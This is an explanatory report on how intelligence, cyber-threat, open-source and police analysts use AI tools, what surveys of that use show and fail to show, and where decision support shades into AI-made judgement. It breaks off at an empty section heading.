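# What intelligence analysts say about AI: surveys of its use, its limits and human oversight

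## Intelligence analysts, their work and the AI tools they use

An intelligence analyst turns collected information into assessments for a decision-maker, such as a president, a police commander or a head of corporate security. An assessment is usually a short written answer to a question about what has happened, what it means or what is likely to happen next. Intelligence agencies have used machine translation and other kinds of AI in this work for years. More recently they have added generative AI, which produces text, images or code on request and includes the large language models behind chatbots.

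Dstl's *Human-centred ways of working with AI in intelligence analysis* (2023), a guide from the British defence ministry's research laboratory, distinguishes puzzles, which have answers that anyone can later check, from mysteries, which do not. The location of an enemy's tanks is a puzzle that more information will solve. A country's foreign policy in ten years is a mystery because it depends on human behaviour, and the analyst can only predict it. An analytic judgement is a conclusion that goes beyond the reported facts, such as what an actor intends or how likely an event is. Much of the argument about AI in intelligence is over who or what makes those judgements.

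### From a question to an answer

Suppose a hostile state moves troops to its neighbour's border, and a president wants to know whether they are there for an exercise or an attack. Agencies call the process of getting from that question to an answer the intelligence cycle, a term that dates from 1948. The CIA's *The intelligence cycle* divides it into five steps: planning and direction, collection, processing, analysis and production, and dissemination.

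In planning, the analyst breaks the president's question into smaller ones that somebody could answer, such as which units have moved and whether field hospitals went with them. The analyst lists what the agency already knows and what it lacks. Other people then do most of the collection. Officers question their agents abroad, satellites photograph the railway yards, and other staff read the local press. The analyst tells the collectors which gaps matter most.

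Processing turns the raw material into a form an analyst can use. The CIA's *1997 Factbook on Intelligence* (1997) lists decryption, translation and "data reduction", which means cutting the material down to a manageable amount. The analyst searches and sorts what remains.

The next step is analysis. The CIA factbook describes analysts as subject specialists who weigh the reliability, validity and relevance of information that is often fragmentary and contradictory. If a defector insists that an attack is coming, the analyst has to consider whether the defector was ever senior enough to know. A photograph of a field hospital may also point to an attack, but armies take field hospitals on exercises too. The analyst has to settle on an answer, decide how confident to be in it, and then write it up, sometimes in a page or less.

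The five steps leave out review and approval, which take up much of the time. Before a draft goes out, colleagues in other agencies comment on it, someone checks the sourcing and a manager approves it. According to a June 2026 essay in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, an analyst may now get machine-generated correlations in seconds and still wait hours or days for these steps. The analysis is then delivered on paper or in a spoken briefing, and the president's follow-up questions start the cycle again.

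In practice, the steps of the intelligence cycle overlap, and analysts go back to collectors halfway through a draft. *Emergent Intelligence* (Grunspan, Smith and VanderVeen, 2025), an article in the CIA's journal which gives its writers' own views, argues that the cycle can no longer keep up with the volume of data and the demand for immediate answers. It proposes that collection, analysis and dissemination run at the same time, with AI moving from a tool to a collaborator. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite imagery for the US government, expects that its kind of data could triple within five to ten years, according to its *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*.

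### Who counts as an analyst

Surveys apply the word "analyst" to people in quite different jobs.

| Group | Works from | Secrecy | What an error can cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government all-source analysts | Every available kind of reporting, secret and open | High: security clearances and closed networks | A bad decision on war, sanctions or diplomacy |
| Open-source investigators | Social media, commercial satellite images, public records | Often low, though some clients want discretion | A false public accusation, or a false lead for a client |
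| Cyber threat analysts | Network logs, malicious software, reports that companies share | Commercial confidentiality | A missed break-in, or effort spent on the wrong threat |
| Crime analysts | Police records, emergency calls, phone data | Privacy law and the rules of evidence | Suspicion of an innocent person, or patrols in the wrong place |
| Corporate risk analysts | News, commercial data, reports from staff | Commercial confidentiality | Harm to employees, or lost money |

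The groups have much in common, and their work overlaps. Ontic's *The Intelligence Cycle Framework* (2024), a sheet from a company that sells software to corporate security teams, teaches those teams the same cycle that the CIA uses and advises them to keep working on any issue they cannot explain in three paragraphs. Some investigators outside government work entirely with open-source intelligence (OSINT), which is drawn from publicly available information, while all-source analysts in government combine it with many other kinds of intelligence.

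Secrecy makes the biggest difference to analysts' use of AI because it limits which tools they can use. Company analysts can use a commercial chatbot if their employer allows it, but government analysts cannot paste secret reports into one and have to wait until their agency installs a chatbot on a closed network. Heavy use of chatbots among company analysts is therefore poor evidence of how much government analysts use them.

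Open material can still carry risks. In November 2026 Outlook India's *CIA Hacked* described a breach of a system that the CIA, the NGA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence use to analyse open sources. The hackers reached no classified information, but agencies buy some of these datasets from commercial vendors, and such data can reveal sensitive details when combined with other sources.

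### The kinds of AI in use

Image recognition, or computer vision, finds and labels objects in pictures and video. The best-known example is NGA Maven, which began in 2017 as a Pentagon project. In *National Security Space Programs*, testimony given to Congress in March 2026, the agency's deputy director, Markham (2026), said that Maven had more than 30,000 active users. Markham added that US military commands reported it had cut the time to detect an object of interest by as much as 80 percent in some cases. Markham also said that automated tools, such as software that spots changes between two images, did about 30 percent of "basic analytic work". However, Maven's users include soldiers as well as analysts, and Markham did not define "basic analytic work" in the testimony.

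MeriTalk's *NGA Official Details AI Blueprint to Operationalize AI Across Agency* quotes Rear Admiral Michael Baker, the agency's associate director for operations, on how analysts work with AI. Baker explained in June 2026 that the computer goes through the images first and helps pick the ones worth looking at, and the analyst then works out what they mean.

Machine translation helps analysts sort foreign-language material in a similar way. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, has software that identifies speakers and translates more than 90 languages, according to The Cipher Brief, so that analysts can concentrate on the relevant fraction of millions of intercepts. An older NSA newsletter, leaked and included in The Intercept's *Snowden Archive*, describes machine translation in over 70 languages as a way to decide whether a text deserves careful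 translation by a human linguist. A later research programme, described by IARPA (2021), the US intelligence agencies' research funder, aimed to make foreign text and speech usable for analysts whatever languages they know. This is a big step because an analyst who cannot read the original cannot check the translation.

Search and ranking tools sort documents by likely importance. GovCIO Media's *AI Helping to Refine Intelligence Analysis* describes the usual method. A trained person marks a sample of documents as important or unimportant, and a model learns from those marks and then goes through the rest far faster than a human could. The NSA wants more of this kind of help. In *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in September that the agency's cybersecurity chief expects tasks that take days or weeks to go "much faster". However, if a tool ranks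 an important document near the bottom of the list, the analyst may never read that far and so may never notice the mistake.

Language models summarise, draft and answer questions. The CIA's OSIRIS platform uses one to summarise open-source material and lets officers question it through a chatbot. In *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, Ewbank, who had run the CIA's digital work for five years, stresses that OSIRIS "does not produce analytic products" and only helps a specialist make sense of the volume of material. Ewbank adds that other AI tools have already processed the material OSIRIS summarises. A mistranslation early in that chain could then appear in a fluent English summary with nothing to mark it as doubtful.

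The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which serves the US military, has a chatbot called ChatDIA. It is the first of its kind on the top-secret network that American intelligence agencies share, according to Breaking Defense's *DIA centralizes AI efforts with Digital Modernization Accelerator*. The agency introduced it on a small scale in autumn 2025 and expanded it that December.

The CIA has since used AI for more than summaries. In April 2026, its deputy director, Michael Ellis, disclosed that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) adds that no human was involved in writing it, which the Defense One article does not mention. Neither article describes the report's contents, so it could have been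 anything from a routine digest to a real assessment.

The newest of these tools are agents, AI systems that carry out a series of steps towards a goal without waiting for a fresh instruction each time. An agent is typically built around a language model and might search a database, open the results and draft a note. *Rear Adm. Michael Baker* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Baker already uses agents in his own work at the NGA. The DIA was further behind in August 2026. DefenseScoop's *DIA’s artificial intelligence chief envisions ‘agent-to-agents’ interactions that support military operations* (2026) reports that the agency's chief AI officer, Major General Robert Kinney, was still talking about building agents over the coming year and about how to use them without over-relying on the technology.

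### Trust, reliance and calibration

Surveys and experiments use several terms, including over-reliance, in a stricter sense than everyday speech does. In the earlier example of troops on the border, the analyst has 200 reports to read, and a language model condenses them into one clear page with the conclusion that the troops have come for an annual exercise. The summary leaves out four reports that mention live ammunition and supplies of blood.

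Trust is a person's belief that a system will perform well, as stated in a survey or interview. An analyst who tells a researcher that AI summaries are usually good is expressing trust. Reliance is what the person does with an output, such as accepting, checking, changing or rejecting it. A person's reliance may not match their stated trust. For example, an analyst who says they deeply distrust AI summaries may still paste one into a draft when a deadline is close.

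Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice despite evidence that it is wrong. The analyst shows this bias if they read one of the ammunition reports in the morning and still approve the summary in the afternoon. The opposite failing is algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject automated advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. An analyst embarrassed by an earlier summary might reject a good one, skim all 200 reports overnight and miss more than the model did.

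Calibration is the match between how much someone relies on a system for a task and how reliable the system is at that task. Suppose a model is good at listing which units are where but poor at flagging reports that do not fit. A well-calibrated analyst would check the list lightly and look for the reports that do not fit themselves. Being enthusiastic about AI in general, or wary of it in general, would not lead an analyst to work this way.

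Measuring any of this in real intelligence work is hard. Dstl researchers found their experiments with analysts less helpful than they had hoped. They could time participants and ask whether they trusted a system, but they rarely knew what would have happened if someone had made a different decision. The armed forces also had few people free to take part in controlled tests.

In decision support, a system supplies material or advice, and a person forms the conclusion and is responsible for it. A human-in-the-loop rule requires a person to review or approve an AI output before it takes effect. An analyst could satisfy that rule with one click to approve the border summary, including the ammunition reports, but the conclusion would then be the analyst's own only in a formal sense.

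Intelligence agencies describe their AI as decision support. In the speech that announced the CIA's plan for AI "coworkers", Ellis promised that AI "won't do the thinking for our analysts", according to Defense One. The agency's director, Ratcliffe (2026), told technology companies in *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit* that "only people can decide which path to follow". On War Room (2026), a US Army War College podcast, Kinney said that AI speeds up human decisions without replacing analysts. All three are leaders describing how the work should go. Analysts often describe their own practice in the same way, with AI supporting the work and humans making the judgments. What do surveys of working analysts show about that division of labour, and does it hold when the output looks right?

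## What analysts say they use AI for

Surveys of analysts usually start with whether people use AI at all, and a "yes" can mean at least four things. Suppose a bank has a team of five who study the hackers likely to attack it, and it buys a software platform with a button that summarises long reports. The organisation now owns an AI tool, even if nobody presses the button. If two of the five press it most mornings, some staff use AI. If the team sets the platform to summarise every report before anyone opens it, AI is part of a fixed workflow. If the team later takes on so many reports that it could not produce its daily bulletin without the summaries, the work depends on AI.

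The head of the team could truthfully tick "we use AI" at any of these stages. The stages do not always come in order. For example, an analyst may paste public reports into a chatbot on a personal phone when the company owns no AI tool.

Survey figures for AI use can vary widely depending on what counts as use. The SANS Institute, an American cybersecurity training company, surveys security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's networks for break-ins. Its *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (2026) reports that 79% of these centres use AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36% have built them into a defined workflow. Dependence on AI seems rarer still. In *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights*, Bromiley (2026) reports that 11% of cybersecurity practitioners call AI mission critical.

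### Cyber threat analysts

The best-documented group works in cyber threat intelligence (CTI), which covers hackers, their methods and their targets. For the 2026 edition of its annual CTI survey, SANS collected answers from 401 cybersecurity professionals around the world between November 2025 and January 2026, and separately questioned 67 security executives. SANS Institute's *91% of CISOs Value Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2026), the press release for the results, states that 45% of organisations used AI in their CTI programmes, mainly to summarise data and write reports, "with the human-in-the-loop model holding firm".

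Two companies that helped to pay for the survey, and that sell threat intelligence themselves, have published more of the numbers. SOCRadar's *2026 SANS CTI Survey Report* (2026) and Flare's *6 Key Findings from the SANS CTI Survey* (2026) both report that a further 32% of organisations plan to use AI. They also agree on the leading tasks:

- summarising data and writing reports (56%)
- parsing data, which means pulling useful items such as the addresses of malicious servers out of messy text and putting them into a standard form (46%)
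- automating steps in a workflow (45%)

Flare adds a fourth figure, 42% for AI embedded in vendors' products. This figure reflects how analysts got the AI, not what they use it for. An analyst may count as a user without choosing to be one if an update adds a summary feature to their usual software.

The 45% figure measures something between owning an AI tool and having some staff who use it. It counts whole organisations, so a team in which one person occasionally tries a chatbot counts the same as a team that runs every report through a language model. Most formal CTI teams have fewer than four full-time staff, according to SANS Institute, so one person's use can be enough for a team to count as using AI. The figure also depends on how well each respondent knows what colleagues do.

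The sponsors' summaries need some care, because they are the only source for the percentages for individual tasks, and some of their other figures differ from those SANS gives. Flare puts the number of respondents at "almost 500", where SANS gives 401. Adding the 67 executives makes 468, which may explain the difference. The sources also disagree about how many programmes track their maturity (roughly, how well developed they are) over time. SANS says in its release that 57% do not. SOCRadar says 57% do and 43% do not, and Flare also gives 43% as the share that does not. SANS ran the survey, so its figure would normally be the one to trust, but the two sponsors agree with each other and the error may be in the release. No finding about AI depends on this figure, but someone has miscopied it.

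### A percentage of whom?

A bigger problem is that neither sponsor states whether the 56% is a share of all respondents or only some of them.

SANS probably put the question about tasks only to organisations that already use AI, because 56% of all organisations cannot be summarising with AI today if only 45% use AI for anything. In that case the share of all respondents is 0.45 × 0.56, or about 25%, roughly 100 of the 401. The claim "More than half of threat intelligence teams write reports with AI" would then overstate the share by a factor of two.

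SANS may also have asked the organisations that plan to use AI. Users and planners together make up 77% of respondents, so 56% of that group would be about 43% of all respondents. The table shows both readings for each figure.

| Use | Published figure | Share of all respondents if only AI users answered | Share of all respondents if planners answered too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising and report writing | 56% | 25% | 43% |
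| Parsing data | 46% | 21% | 35% |
| Workflow automation | 45% | 20% | 35% |
| AI embedded in vendors' products | 42% | 19% | 32% |

The last column combines people who already use AI for a task with people who plan to. The share of all respondents who now use it for summarising could therefore be anywhere from 11%, if all those planning to use AI ticked that box, to 43%, if none of them did.

The previous year's questionnaire gives some support to this second reading. *SANS 2025 CTI Survey* (Brown and Sfakianakis, 2025) asked in which phases organisations were "either using or planning to use AI", and how valuable it was there. About 69% of respondents answered for the analysis phase, including those who chose "unsure". Only a little over a third of organisations were using AI that year, so many of those rating its value must have been rating something they did not yet have.

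It is unclear from SANS's release and the sponsors' summaries whether SANS worded the 2026 question the same way. The order of the tasks is the same on either reading, so it is fairly safe to say that summarising and report writing come first, but that doesn't establish that most CTI teams use AI for either.

### How fast use has grown

AI use among CTI teams has roughly doubled in two years. SANS Institute's *SANS 2024 CTI Survey* (2024) reported that nearly a quarter of 811 respondents already used AI in their programmes and another 38% planned to. The 2025 edition, with 489 responses, found that more than a third of organisations used it, and the figure reached 45% in 2026.

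Some of that growth may come from changes in who answered. In 2024 the largest group of respondents worked for organisations with 100,000 staff or more, while in 2025 almost half worked for organisations with no more than 1,000. SANS did not survey the same people each year, so these figures can't show how many teams changed what they do.

If all the organisations that planned to adopt AI in 2024 had done so, more than 60% would have been using it by the 2026 survey. The comparison is rough because the samples differ, but it suggests that plans to adopt AI are a poor guide to whether organisations will be using it within two years. The same caution applies to the 32% who now plan to adopt it.

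Many respondents are not analysts in the narrow sense. SANS has published a fuller breakdown for 2025 than its release gives for 2026. Of the 489 people Brown and Sfakianakis counted in 2025, 101 were CTI analysts by job title, 93 were threat researchers or research engineers, 75 worked in security operations and 42 were managers or directors. The largest group by industry, 191 people, worked for cybersecurity service providers, which may well adopt new software sooner than a ministry or a hospital would. Only 53, about 11%, worked in government. Because the survey covers threat intelligence, we can learn little from their answers about government analysts who assess foreign armies.

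Respondents in 2025 thought AI most useful for working through material. About half rated its value in the analysis phase as medium or high, against 29% for dissemination, when a team sends out its findings. SANS used "analysis" narrowly in this question, describing it as helping analysts to "prioritize and process vast amounts of information through scoring and summarization". Most of that would count as processing in the CIA's intelligence cycle.

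One financial institution told SANS that automation and AI had cut the time it took to deliver intelligence summaries by 60%, and that its team tailored newsletters to different readers. It did not separate the effect of AI from that of ordinary automation, which is a common difficulty. In the same survey, 74% of respondents had built tools into their processes to support automation, about twice the share that used AI. Automation does not always involve AI; a script that copies threat data from one program to another every hour does not need it. The 45% who named "workflow automation" in 2026 may therefore have meant different things by it.

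*A SoK for SoCs* (2026), a much smaller survey, questioned 18 practitioners who routinely produce and share threat intelligence, in five organisations with dedicated teams for it. Eight had more than five years' experience in cybersecurity. The 11 questions covered the data they start from, how far they have automated its analysis and what difficulties they face. On language models, the survey sought their views on the technology's potential rather than their current use of it. Eighteen people from five organisations also cannot represent the whole profession.

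### Open-source and corporate analysts

Blackdot Solutions, a British company that sells software for open-source investigations, surveyed users of open-source intelligence in the UK and Europe for its first *State of OSINT* report. The respondents worked in financial services, multinational companies, professional services and the public sector. Around three-quarters expected AI to have its greatest impact in data collection, processing and analysis, according to SecurityBrief UK's *OSINT investigators battle data glut & scarcity with AI* (2026). More than half named speed and efficiency as the main benefits.

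These answers do not fit any of the four meanings of use, because Blackdot's published findings on AI are about expectations, which investigators could have without ever using a chatbot. "Collection, processing and analysis" also covers most of the intelligence cycle, so the three-quarters figure barely narrows down the tasks. Press coverage of the survey gives no sample size, so it is unclear how many people that figure represents. In both *New 'State of OSINT' report reveals data challenges and optimism around AI* (Jones, 2025) and the SecurityBrief article, Blackdot's chief executive goes straight from the findings to the company's own automation product.

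The survey is more useful on why investigators want help. Those in financial and professional services complained of having more material than they could handle, while those in the public sector and in large companies had trouble getting access to relevant data. AI that summarises and sorts would help the investigators with too much material but would do much less for a public-sector investigator who lacks permission to see a register.

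*Beyond the Chatbot* (2026), a questionnaire from the ARIM Network and RiskInt.ai, may soon provide better data on corporate risk analysts. It covers the use of generative AI at each stage of the intelligence cycle. The organisers write in the introduction that "no systematic data exists" on how widely or deeply the profession has adopted AI. Analysts, team leaders and consultants can take part, including those in government. The organisers promise an industry report, but no results appear to be public yet. The results will be more informative about analysts if they are reported separately from the directors who manage them.

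Journalists do some of the same work as open-source investigators and have been more open about it. *AI and OSINT Tool Use Among Journalists*, from BECID, a Baltic centre that works against disinformation, reports on a May 2026 survey of journalists. They used AI mostly for document analysis, transcription, translation, language editing, background research and data analysis. For verifying sources, locating images and checking people against sanctions lists, they named OSINT tools instead. Intelligence analysts may use AI in similar ways, but journalists publish under their own names and don't face secrecy rules like those of an intelligence agency.

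### Police and crime analysts

The evidence on police analysts comes mainly from surveys and meetings that mix them with other staff. In April 2026 the National Policing Institute, an American research organisation, brought together police chiefs, sheriffs, crime analysts and technology officers from 13 agencies, mostly on the West Coast. Microsoft hosted the meeting and helped pay for it. Of the agencies represented, 83% had formally deployed at least one AI tool, according to the institute's *The AI Adoption Strategy Gap in Policing* (2026).

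That percentage cannot be a share of 13 agencies, since 10 out of 13 is 77% and 11 out of 13 is 85%. The institute also reported from the meeting that 61% of agencies had a person or committee in charge of AI governance and 44% had trained nobody in AI. All three figures would fit a group of 18 people (15, 11 and 8 of them), so the institute probably polled individuals, some of whom came from the same agency. These leaders had accepted an invitation to talk about AI, so their answers are a poor basis for estimates about American policing as a whole.

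The 83% measures ownership, but a participant described officers and deputies using AI without a policy or anyone's approval: "But they are using it". The National Policing Institute's *AI is already in your department* says the same of analysts and command staff in many agencies. A count of deployed tools would miss this unapproved use. A survey of staff could also miss it, since people have an obvious reason not to mention it.

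The uses that most interested participants included writing reports, analysing crime data and scheduling staff. Over two weekends, one deputy built an application that transcribes investigative interviews, and the agency now uses it. Apart from crime analysis, most of these uses are police administration or detective work, and the meeting produced no separate account of what the crime analysts use AI for.

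Larger surveys have the same weakness. Cellebrite, which sells tools for extracting evidence from phones, received more than 2,000 responses from 97 countries for its *2025 Industry Trends Survey*, but it pooled analysts with forensic examiners, investigators, prosecutors and police chiefs. The pooled results therefore don't show how crime analysts use AI.

Crime linkage means finding offences that the same person may have committed. *How Analysts Use AI in High-Stakes Crime Linkage* (Woodhams, Burrell and colleagues, 2026) describes specialists who search large crime databases by hand for similarities in behaviour and circumstances. The work is slow and tiring, and it can repeatedly expose analysts to disturbing material. The search seems an obvious use for AI. Deciding that the same person probably committed two attacks seems less clearly suited to it, because that decision can put an innocent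 person under suspicion.

### Government analysts

No public survey has a representative sample of government all-source analysts. Agencies may well have surveyed their own staff but have not published the results. The public evidence consists of officials' statements, counts of users and a few small studies.

Outside surveys seldom reach these analysts. In March 2023 the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, asked 299 current and former national security officials how well intelligence agencies support policymakers. SCSP reported in The Cipher Brief that 86 replied, of whom 5.8%, or five people, were analysts. The survey was not about the use of AI, and five analysts would have been too few to settle much about it.

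The most specific list of tasks comes from a manager, Lakshmi Raman, then the CIA's director of AI innovation. In a speech that Defense One (2024) reported in July 2024, Raman said that US intelligence analysts were using generative AI in classified settings to search for and discover material, to help with writing, and to brainstorm. Raman did not say how many analysts did each of these things, or how often.

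Counts of users fill part of that gap. The Indiana Lawyer's *Takeaways*, a 2024 news report, reported that thousands of analysts across the 18 US intelligence agencies used OSIRIS, the CIA's tool for open-source material. The count shows that use went well beyond a pilot project, but it does not separate analysts who log in once a month from those who start every morning with a summary. It also cannot be converted to a percentage without the total number of analysts.

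Other evidence from the same year points to much more restraint. *The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024), by the same think tank (SCSP) and the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), found that managers of analysts in the United States and Australia had banned generative AI or limited it to narrow uses such as summarising. They worried about its flaws and the lack of legal and policy guidance, and some doubted that it could add much to the work of a trained specialist. Both accounts can be true, because thousands of people can use an approved tool on open sources while their managers keep generative AI away from the assessments themselves. Both are more than two years old, and agencies have since brought in chatbots on secret networks and begun work on agents.

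*Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images* (2026) studied 32 intelligence analysts recruited through the Laboratory for Analytic Sciences at North Carolina State University. Before the experiment, roughly a third described their use of generative AI as rare, a third as occasional and a third as frequent. The researchers collected this as background and did not set out to measure use at work, so the answers may include personal use. People who agree to join a study on AI images may also be more curious about AI than their colleagues. Still, the spread is a reason not to write about analysts as if they all worked alike.

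### Which tasks recur, and which stay with people

Most of these sources measured use in its weaker senses. SANS counted ownership and staff use together, the National Policing Institute counted deployed tools, and the North Carolina study asked individuals how often they use AI but not what for. None of them found out whether intelligence analysts use AI as part of a fixed workflow, or whether they could still do their jobs without it.

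People in different fields agree more about which tasks they use AI for than the uneven evidence would suggest. Cyber threat analysts and government analysts mention summarising and help with writing, and police leaders mention report writing. Several groups mention searching large collections or extracting facts from them. Police and journalists mention transcription, and journalists also mention translation, as do the intelligence agencies in accounts of their own tools. In most of these tasks, the analyst has too much text or speech to get through and can go back to the original if the output looks odd.

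Analysts say they want similar kinds of help. For *SmartBook* (2023), a project to build software that drafts situation reports, researchers interviewed intelligence analysts over two weeks and then worked through designs with them. The participants wanted tools that would reduce their mental load and free them for strategic work.

Analysts rarely list analytic judgement among their uses of AI. Many probably do keep such judgements for themselves, but the surveys are weak evidence of this because respondents can only choose from the options offered. In the 2025 SANS survey, the option for analysis was about scoring and summarising, and none of the five phases listed covered reaching a conclusion with AI's help. An analyst who had asked a chatbot which hacking group was responsible for an attack, and then agreed with the answer, would have had no obvious place to report it.

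Some of the uses analysts named also come close to judgement. Brainstorming can supply the explanation the analyst ends up adopting. The Cipher Brief reports that Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, expects AI to help analysts test their conclusions as well as draft reports. The most common answer, "data summarization and report writing", covers both having a model condense ten news articles and having it write the paragraph explaining what they mean.

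## Decision support and where judgement begins

Using AI to condense ten articles and using it to write the paragraph that explains them can both be called decision support. The term fits only if a person still forms the conclusion and takes responsibility for it, and a colleague must be able to check that the person did both.

An analyst forms a conclusion by weighing the evidence when they could still reach a different answer. The conclusion is their own if they can defend it with reasons drawn from that evidence. If a manager asks why an assessment treats the troops on the border as part of an exercise, the analyst might answer, "The same brigades came last October, and they left their ammunition at base." Answering "It was in the summary" would not give a reason from the evidence, even if the summary is right.

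### Four ways to divide the work

Decision support differs from automation, delegation and co-authorship, though all four can involve the same software.

| Arrangement | What the system does | What the analyst does | On the border |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision support | Supplies material or advice | Reaches the conclusion and can defend it | A model lists the units that have moved, and the analyst works out why |
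| Automation | Acts on its own output | Sets the rules and may review the results later | Software alerts the operations centre when it counts 50 new vehicles |
| Delegation | Answers the question | Accepts the answer | The analyst asks a chatbot "exercise or attack?" and passes on the reply |
| Co-authorship | Writes a draft | Edits it | A model writes the assessment, and the analyst changes two sentences and signs it |

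An analyst can move between these arrangements while using the same software. Asking a chatbot to criticise a finished draft is decision support, even though the chatbot is commenting on the conclusion itself. If the analyst has it fill in a table of troop numbers and never checks the rows, they have delegated the table. A list of an agency's tools therefore can't show which arrangement its analysts work under, and neither can survey figures on which tasks they use AI for.

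Co-authorship with AI is the hardest use to classify because the finished text may not show how much judgement the analyst exercised. One analyst may check every sentence of the AI's draft against the reports and reach a conclusion they could defend to anyone, while another may only correct the grammar, and the president could receive the same page from either.

### Five tasks, from translation to probability

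Even in translation, which looks like the safest use of AI in intelligence work, the software chooses between possible meanings before the analyst sees the text. The Russian word *gotovo* can mean that something is ready or that it is finished. If an officer says it about explosives under a bridge, the bridge may be about to fall or may already be down. Unless the software shows the alternatives, an analyst who knows no Russian can't tell that the word was ambiguous. Translation can still be decision support if a linguist checks the passages that matter.

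Ranking is harder. If an analyst has 10,000 reports and time to read 200, the ranking determines which 200 get read. Suppose 100 of the reports are important and the tool puts 90 of them in the top 200, which would be a good result. A model trained on reports that people marked as important will tend to rank similar ones higher, so the ten it misses may well be unlike those earlier reports. The analyst could then read 90 reports consistent with a military exercise and miss the ten that point to an attack.

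Summarising those 200 reports involves more choices: what to leave out, what to put first and how firmly to state each claim. A summary can turn "A source with uncertain access claims that the troops will leave on Friday" into "the troops will leave on Friday". It can also make five reports that all trace back to one driver look like five confirmations. Analysts can question a tool such as the CIA's OSIRIS, which helps with doubts they already have, but they are unlikely to ask about a report they have never heard of.

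Key judgements are the main conclusions of an assessment, and they usually come at the top. An AI system that drafts one has already selected an answer and the alternatives to mention. If the draft reads "the troop deployment is probably an annual exercise, though an attack is possible", the analyst will probably look for evidence on those two explanations and may never consider that the deployment is a bluff to win concessions in a trade dispute.

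Even brainstorming can involve this kind of choice. SCSP and ASPI suggest asking a language model for the "ten most likely reasons" for civil unrest in a country, and argue that the answers need to be plausible more than explainable. But to produce that list, the model has to rank possible causes by likelihood and leave out any below the top ten.

The probability a system gives for an attack depends on what counts as an attack, the period covered, and which past cases are treated as similar. Suppose five of 20 earlier build-ups on a border ended in an attack, which gives 25%. If only the eight build-ups with field hospitals count, and all five attacks were among them, the figure is 63%. Under the American agencies' analytic standards, the first figure is "unlikely" and the second is "likely". An analyst who sees only the number can't tell which set of cases produced it. They could use it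 as support by making their own estimate first and then looking into any large difference.

The later tasks are more difficult, but their choices are not always harder to notice. An analyst who sees a probability knows it is a judgement that can be disputed. Ranking a list also involves judgement, but analysts may not think to question the result because it looks like routine sorting.

### The argument from selection and framing

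These cases suggest a general argument against the idea that AI can stay on the processing side of the work and leave judgement alone:

1. A conclusion depends on which evidence the analyst sees and how it is framed.
2. Ranking selects evidence, and summarising both selects and frames it.
3. So a tool that only ranks and summarises still affects the conclusion.

The first premise matters most when the evidence is thin or mixed. If all 200 reports describe tanks crossing the border, any accurate summary will mention the attack. But SCSP and ASPI observe that an assessment's central argument typically rests on a few strong pieces of evidence, so losing one of them can change the answer. The second premise is hard to deny, since a ranking saves time only by selecting some reports over others.

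By this argument, even a tool confined to "processing" can affect the analysis. That does not mean the tool makes the judgement, and its effect may be good. SCSP and ASPI suggest that language models could weigh large amounts of material without the cherry-picking that comes from an analyst's existing views.

*The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (Pfaff, 2026), published in the CIA's journal, supports the same conclusion. It describes "sensemaking" as the core of analysts' work, which includes detecting patterns, forming hypotheses, choosing between competing interpretations and assessing confidence. Software that flags trends in incoming reports is detecting patterns, so by this account AI is already taking part in sensemaking well before anyone asks it for a draft.

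One reply is that people also select information for others, and relying on their selection doesn't mean giving up one's own judgement. A junior colleague sorts the morning's reports, and a search engine orders its results. An intelligence agency does the same for a president on a far larger scale, and presidents still exercise judgement. Writing under the pen name William Martin, a counterintelligence analyst makes delegation part of the definition of intelligence in *AI and Expertise*, a 2026 article for the CIA's journal. Martin describes decision-makers as handing over their "senses and sense-making" to an intelligence service because they cannot sit in on a foreign government's meetings or watch its missile sites themselves.

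This reply shows that there is nothing inherently wrong with AI selecting evidence, but not that it carries the same risks as selection by people. An analyst can ask a junior colleague what they set aside, and over several months will learn what that colleague tends to miss. Colleagues also have different blind spots, so one may catch what another misses. If thousands of analysts use the same model, it may put the same report at the bottom of every list. An analyst using a search engine at least chooses the search terms, and so has some idea of what they haven't looked for.

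Human selection often leaves no record. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* points out that the finished report leaves out the alternatives an analyst considered and the source biases they weighed. It argues that well-designed AI tools could record these steps so that other people can search and audit them. If a ranking tool stored its score for each of the 10,000 reports, its selection would be easier to inspect than that of a tired officer who skimmed them, though somebody would still have to look at the scores.

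SCSP and ASPI propose treating an AI system as an intelligence source when nobody can fully explain its output, and judging it on its past performance, as agencies do with human sources. This would give analysts something like the knowledge they build up about a colleague. The approach should work better for factual questions, such as where tanks are located, than for questions about a foreign leader's intentions, where the answer may take years to emerge or never become clear.

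A second reply is that analysts can always go back to the sources. This works well for checking the claims in an output. If a summary cites a particular report for the claim that the troops will leave on Friday, an analyst can check it in a minute. But to be sure that the summary has left out nothing important, the analyst would have to read everything, which they used the tool to avoid.

SCSP and ASPI also suggest that people spot-check randomly selected inputs. In the ranking example, ten important reports are among the 9,800 that the analyst has not read. If the analyst doubled their reading by picking another 200 at random, they would have about a 19% chance of finding at least one of the ten. Random checks are good at exposing frequent errors but poor at catching a few rare ones.

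A targeted search would do better. An analyst who knows that armies move blood supplies forward before an attack can search for "blood" and find the missing report in seconds. But knowing what to search for depends on expertise, and the tools may change how analysts acquire it. At the SCSP and ASPI workshops, practitioners warned against AI that screens out all but the most relevant material. They saw expertise as a by-product of sorting through reports, including marginal ones, which help analysts notice connections that nobody asked about.

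Hepenstal, Zhang and colleagues interviewed six intelligence analysts about how they make decisions during an analysis task. In *An analysis of expertise in intelligence analysis*, they raise a similar concern, arguing that designers of AI systems need to understand how analysts gain expertise so that the systems do not get in the way of it. The sample was small and included only experienced analysts. Going back to the sources may work well for analysts like them, who know what a normal set of reports looks like, and less well for a recruit who has only ever seen the top 200.

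### Where the CIA and the NGA draw the line

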